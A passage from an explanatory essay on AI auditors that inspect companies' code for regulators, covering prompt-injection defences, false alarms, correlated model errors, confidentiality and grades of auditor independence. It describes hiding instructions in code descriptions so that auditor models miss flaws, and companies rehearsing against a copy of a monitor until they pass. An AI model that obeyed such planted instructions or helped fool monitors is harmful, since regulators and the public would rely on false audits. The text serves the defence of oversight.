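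Telling Copilot to ignore the descriptions restored all the detections it had lost. Giving Claude Code similar instructions and also removing the descriptions restored 94% of its lost detections. An interpreter AI sometimes needs the descriptions, because a regulator may want to know whether a bank's program does what the bank says it does. The AI could inspect the code and record what it found before reading the bank's description.

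Removing comments from the code is less clearly a good idea. In Thornton's tests, it reduced one model's detection rate from 93% to 89%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Thornton advises against removing comments because they can help weaker models understand code. Inspecting each program twice, with and without its comments, gave a detection rate of 96.1%.

The most successful defence in Thornton's tests was showing the model warnings from a conventional program that searches code for known types of flaw. This raised the detection rate to 96.9% and caught 47% of the flaws that models had missed. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, because Thornton had confirmed beforehand that such tools could find every flaw in his test.

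None of these results guarantees protection against an attacker who keeps adapting, and most published defences against prompt injection have failed against such attackers. Rowstron accepts that an auditor that has to read the files can't avoid reading any instructions hidden in them. His system tries to deter people from planting instructions by keeping a signed record of what the auditor read, which would include any hidden instruction that worked. If the owner hides a file from the auditor's searches, the auditor can notice this when it later opens the file and stop the audit.

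The owner keeps the detailed record. A regulator would need both a reason to suspect cheating and the legal power to demand the record, so the deterrent is weak for a company that expects nobody to check it.

### False alarms and missed flaws

People can falsify a system's explanations, so an interpreter AI should check them against what the system does. But the interpreter's own report can be wrong even if nobody interferes. In Mitropoulos and colleagues' experiments, models reported flaws in code that programmers had already repaired.

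A false alarm could delay a company's product or cause the company to lose a licence. An interpreter AI should therefore identify the lines of code behind each finding, so that a person or a conventional program can check it. Mitropoulos and colleagues required this of their models to prevent vague answers. Identifying the code makes an invented finding easier to reject, but doesn't ensure that a finding is right.

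A regulator also needs to know how often the AI raises false alarms, because an AI that reported a flaw in every program would never miss a flawed one. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) recommends that auditors publish their detection rate and false alarm rate together. Thornton measured only the detection rate, so his results don't show how many false alarms the models would have raised.

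Some flaws were difficult for almost every model. Four of the five commercial models missed a login flaw in which the program's running time revealed secret data. For example, a program that checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake takes slightly longer when more of the guess is right. The program still accepts correct passwords and rejects wrong ones, so an inspector who checks only its results will find nothing wrong.

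If the models' mistakes had been unrelated, the chance of four or more missing the same flaw anywhere in the 100 programs would have been only about 1%. This suggests that the models had difficulty with the same things.

### Errors that models share

Asking several AI systems for their opinion helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes. The number of independent opinions from n judges is

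n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. Nine judges provide two independent opinions if ρ is about 0.44. With the same correlation, a hundred judges would provide only about 2.3.

The correlation also affects a second inspection. Suppose two AI systems each miss 10% of flaws. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same flaw 1% of the time. With a ρ of 0.44, this rises to

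0.1² + 0.44 × 0.1 × 0.9

or about 5%. The cited study tested models that judged generated text, so the correlation could be higher or lower for models that inspect code.

Duddu and He's experiment shows how easily shared errors can enter a test. They deliberately chose a screening model, Qwen3-8B, from a different family than the models it supervised. But they also used Qwen3-8B to count the indirect leaks that remained after screening. The count could therefore miss the same leaks that the screening missed, so the real leak rate may be higher than they reported.

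People also make related mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than expected by chance. For important findings, a different kind of check is probably better than another model. A conventional program could recalculate the bank's scores exactly, and a person could investigate whether the bank's account of its lending made sense.

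### One inspector with many companies' secrets

If the same interpreter AI inspected fifty lenders, a thief who broke into it might obtain the secrets of all fifty, whereas a thief who breaks into one lender's computers can steal only that lender's model. An attacker could also study the AI's weaknesses and hide the same instructions in every program it inspected.

Rowstron's design reduces the first risk. His auditor keeps no memory after a session, and the files stay on the owner's computers until the auditor requests them. Someone who broke into a session could read only what the auditor had already received or could still request.

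If the auditor relies on another company's model, as Rowstron's did, that company becomes a target too. An owner can use its own account with that company so that any confidentiality agreement they already have applies, though this wouldn't stop a thief. Running the model inside an enclave would protect better, unless someone broke the enclave's hardware.

A regulator could also divide the companies among several interpreter AIs run by different organisations. One break-in would then expose fewer secrets, and if the AIs used different models, one hidden instruction would be less likely to work on all of them.

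### Who should receive the findings

An AI that understands a program well enough to judge it can also find its security flaws, as Anthropic's thousands of reports to open-source projects have shown. An attacker posing as a verifier might need only one answer from the AI to learn that the bank's login system has a flaw worth looking for. Reports of repaired flaws can also help attackers. Mitropoulos and colleagues studied an attack in which the attacker uses a project's public history to choose an old flaw to bring back.

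In Rowstron's system, only the owner can read the detailed report. This works well for security flaws, which the owner can fix, but a bank could ignore a report that it discriminates against applicants.

The bank and the regulator should agree before the audit who will receive which findings. The AI could report security flaws to the bank with a deadline for fixing them, and tell the regulator only how serious they were and whether the bank had met the deadline. It could send evidence of discrimination directly to the regulator. The bank shouldn't be able to block those findings by calling them trade secrets, though the regulator might still have to keep the underlying details confidential.

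### Who checks the interpreter AI?

A second AI could check the first, but it would need checking too. In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, the Etzionis argue that people should have the final say over both the working system and the AI that oversees it, because the people who build and use these systems are responsible for them. They say that both systems should have an off switch and that neither should be completely autonomous.

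A wrong report from an interpreter AI may look just like a right one, so the people in charge need a way to test the AI. They also need an off switch to use once someone has noticed a problem.

In R Street Institute's *Experts*, the policy researcher Caleb Watney suggests making a guardian's inputs and functions public so that "everyone watches the watcher". Outside experts could then look for weaknesses, but a dishonest company could also test its program against its own copy of the guardian until the program passed, much as an attacker practises on a substitute model. Secrecy would offer limited protection, especially if the interpreter AI used a model that anyone could buy access to. Regulators should probably change the questions and tests between audits, on the assumption that companies will rehearse.

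Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an auditor's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What it shares with the system it checks | How reliable the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system itself or its operators | The same model, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different model version, but some of the same tools or hosting | Logs that the operator could alter |
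| 2 | An outside organisation that the company pays | At most the same cloud service | Signed records that nobody can later alter unnoticed |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays | No AI components | Records produced inside an enclave or with a similar guarantee |

The lowest of the three grades becomes the overall grade. Suppose the bank used a language model to handle complaints, and a regulator appointed an auditor that used the same model and tools. The auditor would get a 3 for control but a 0 overall, because anything that fooled the bank's model would probably fool the auditor's too. If a company won't disclose which components it uses, the auditor can get no more than a 1 in that column. An AI can gather evidence, but a named person with the authority to withhold approval must sign the final opinion.

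Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculated how much independence might matter. In their model, an internal team that used an AI from the same family and ordinary logs would find and report 5.9% of the faults that the system had missed and the team could in principle see. An outside firm with different technology and evidence from an enclave would find and report at least 77.3%. These figures follow from assumed probabilities, not from tests of real auditors, and other plausible assumptions moved the 5.9% figure to between 2.0% and 15.7%.

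The overall grade can also be misleading. An internal team with grades of 1, 3 and 3 gets a 1 overall, but in the model it found at least 51.6% of faults, compared with at least 45.8% for an auditor with a 2 in every column. A regulator should therefore read all three grades, as Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend.

An interpreter AI with three high grades may still be bad at its job. Regulators could test it by adding programs with known flaws to the ones it reviews, along with sound programs to measure false alarms. These tests would better inform the people in charge but would not remove the need to trust them, because someone would have to design the tests well.

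The problem is harder between countries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how governments could check that others were keeping to an agreement. Giving foreign inspectors access to a country's code would create privacy and security risks. An AI might one day review the code instead and report only whether the code complied. The paper suggests that countries could jointly build an AI to test each other's models, since they might trust it more than a foreign government's employees.

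In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that AI could do confidential inspection work in one to four years. The AI would have to be competent, trustworthy and resistant to manipulation, and they warned that models capable enough for some tasks might not be trustworthy. A government trying to cheat could also spend far more than a bank could on attacking the AI inspector. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower protections and staff interviews to be critical if countries need to verify an agreement soon, because neither depends on new technology.
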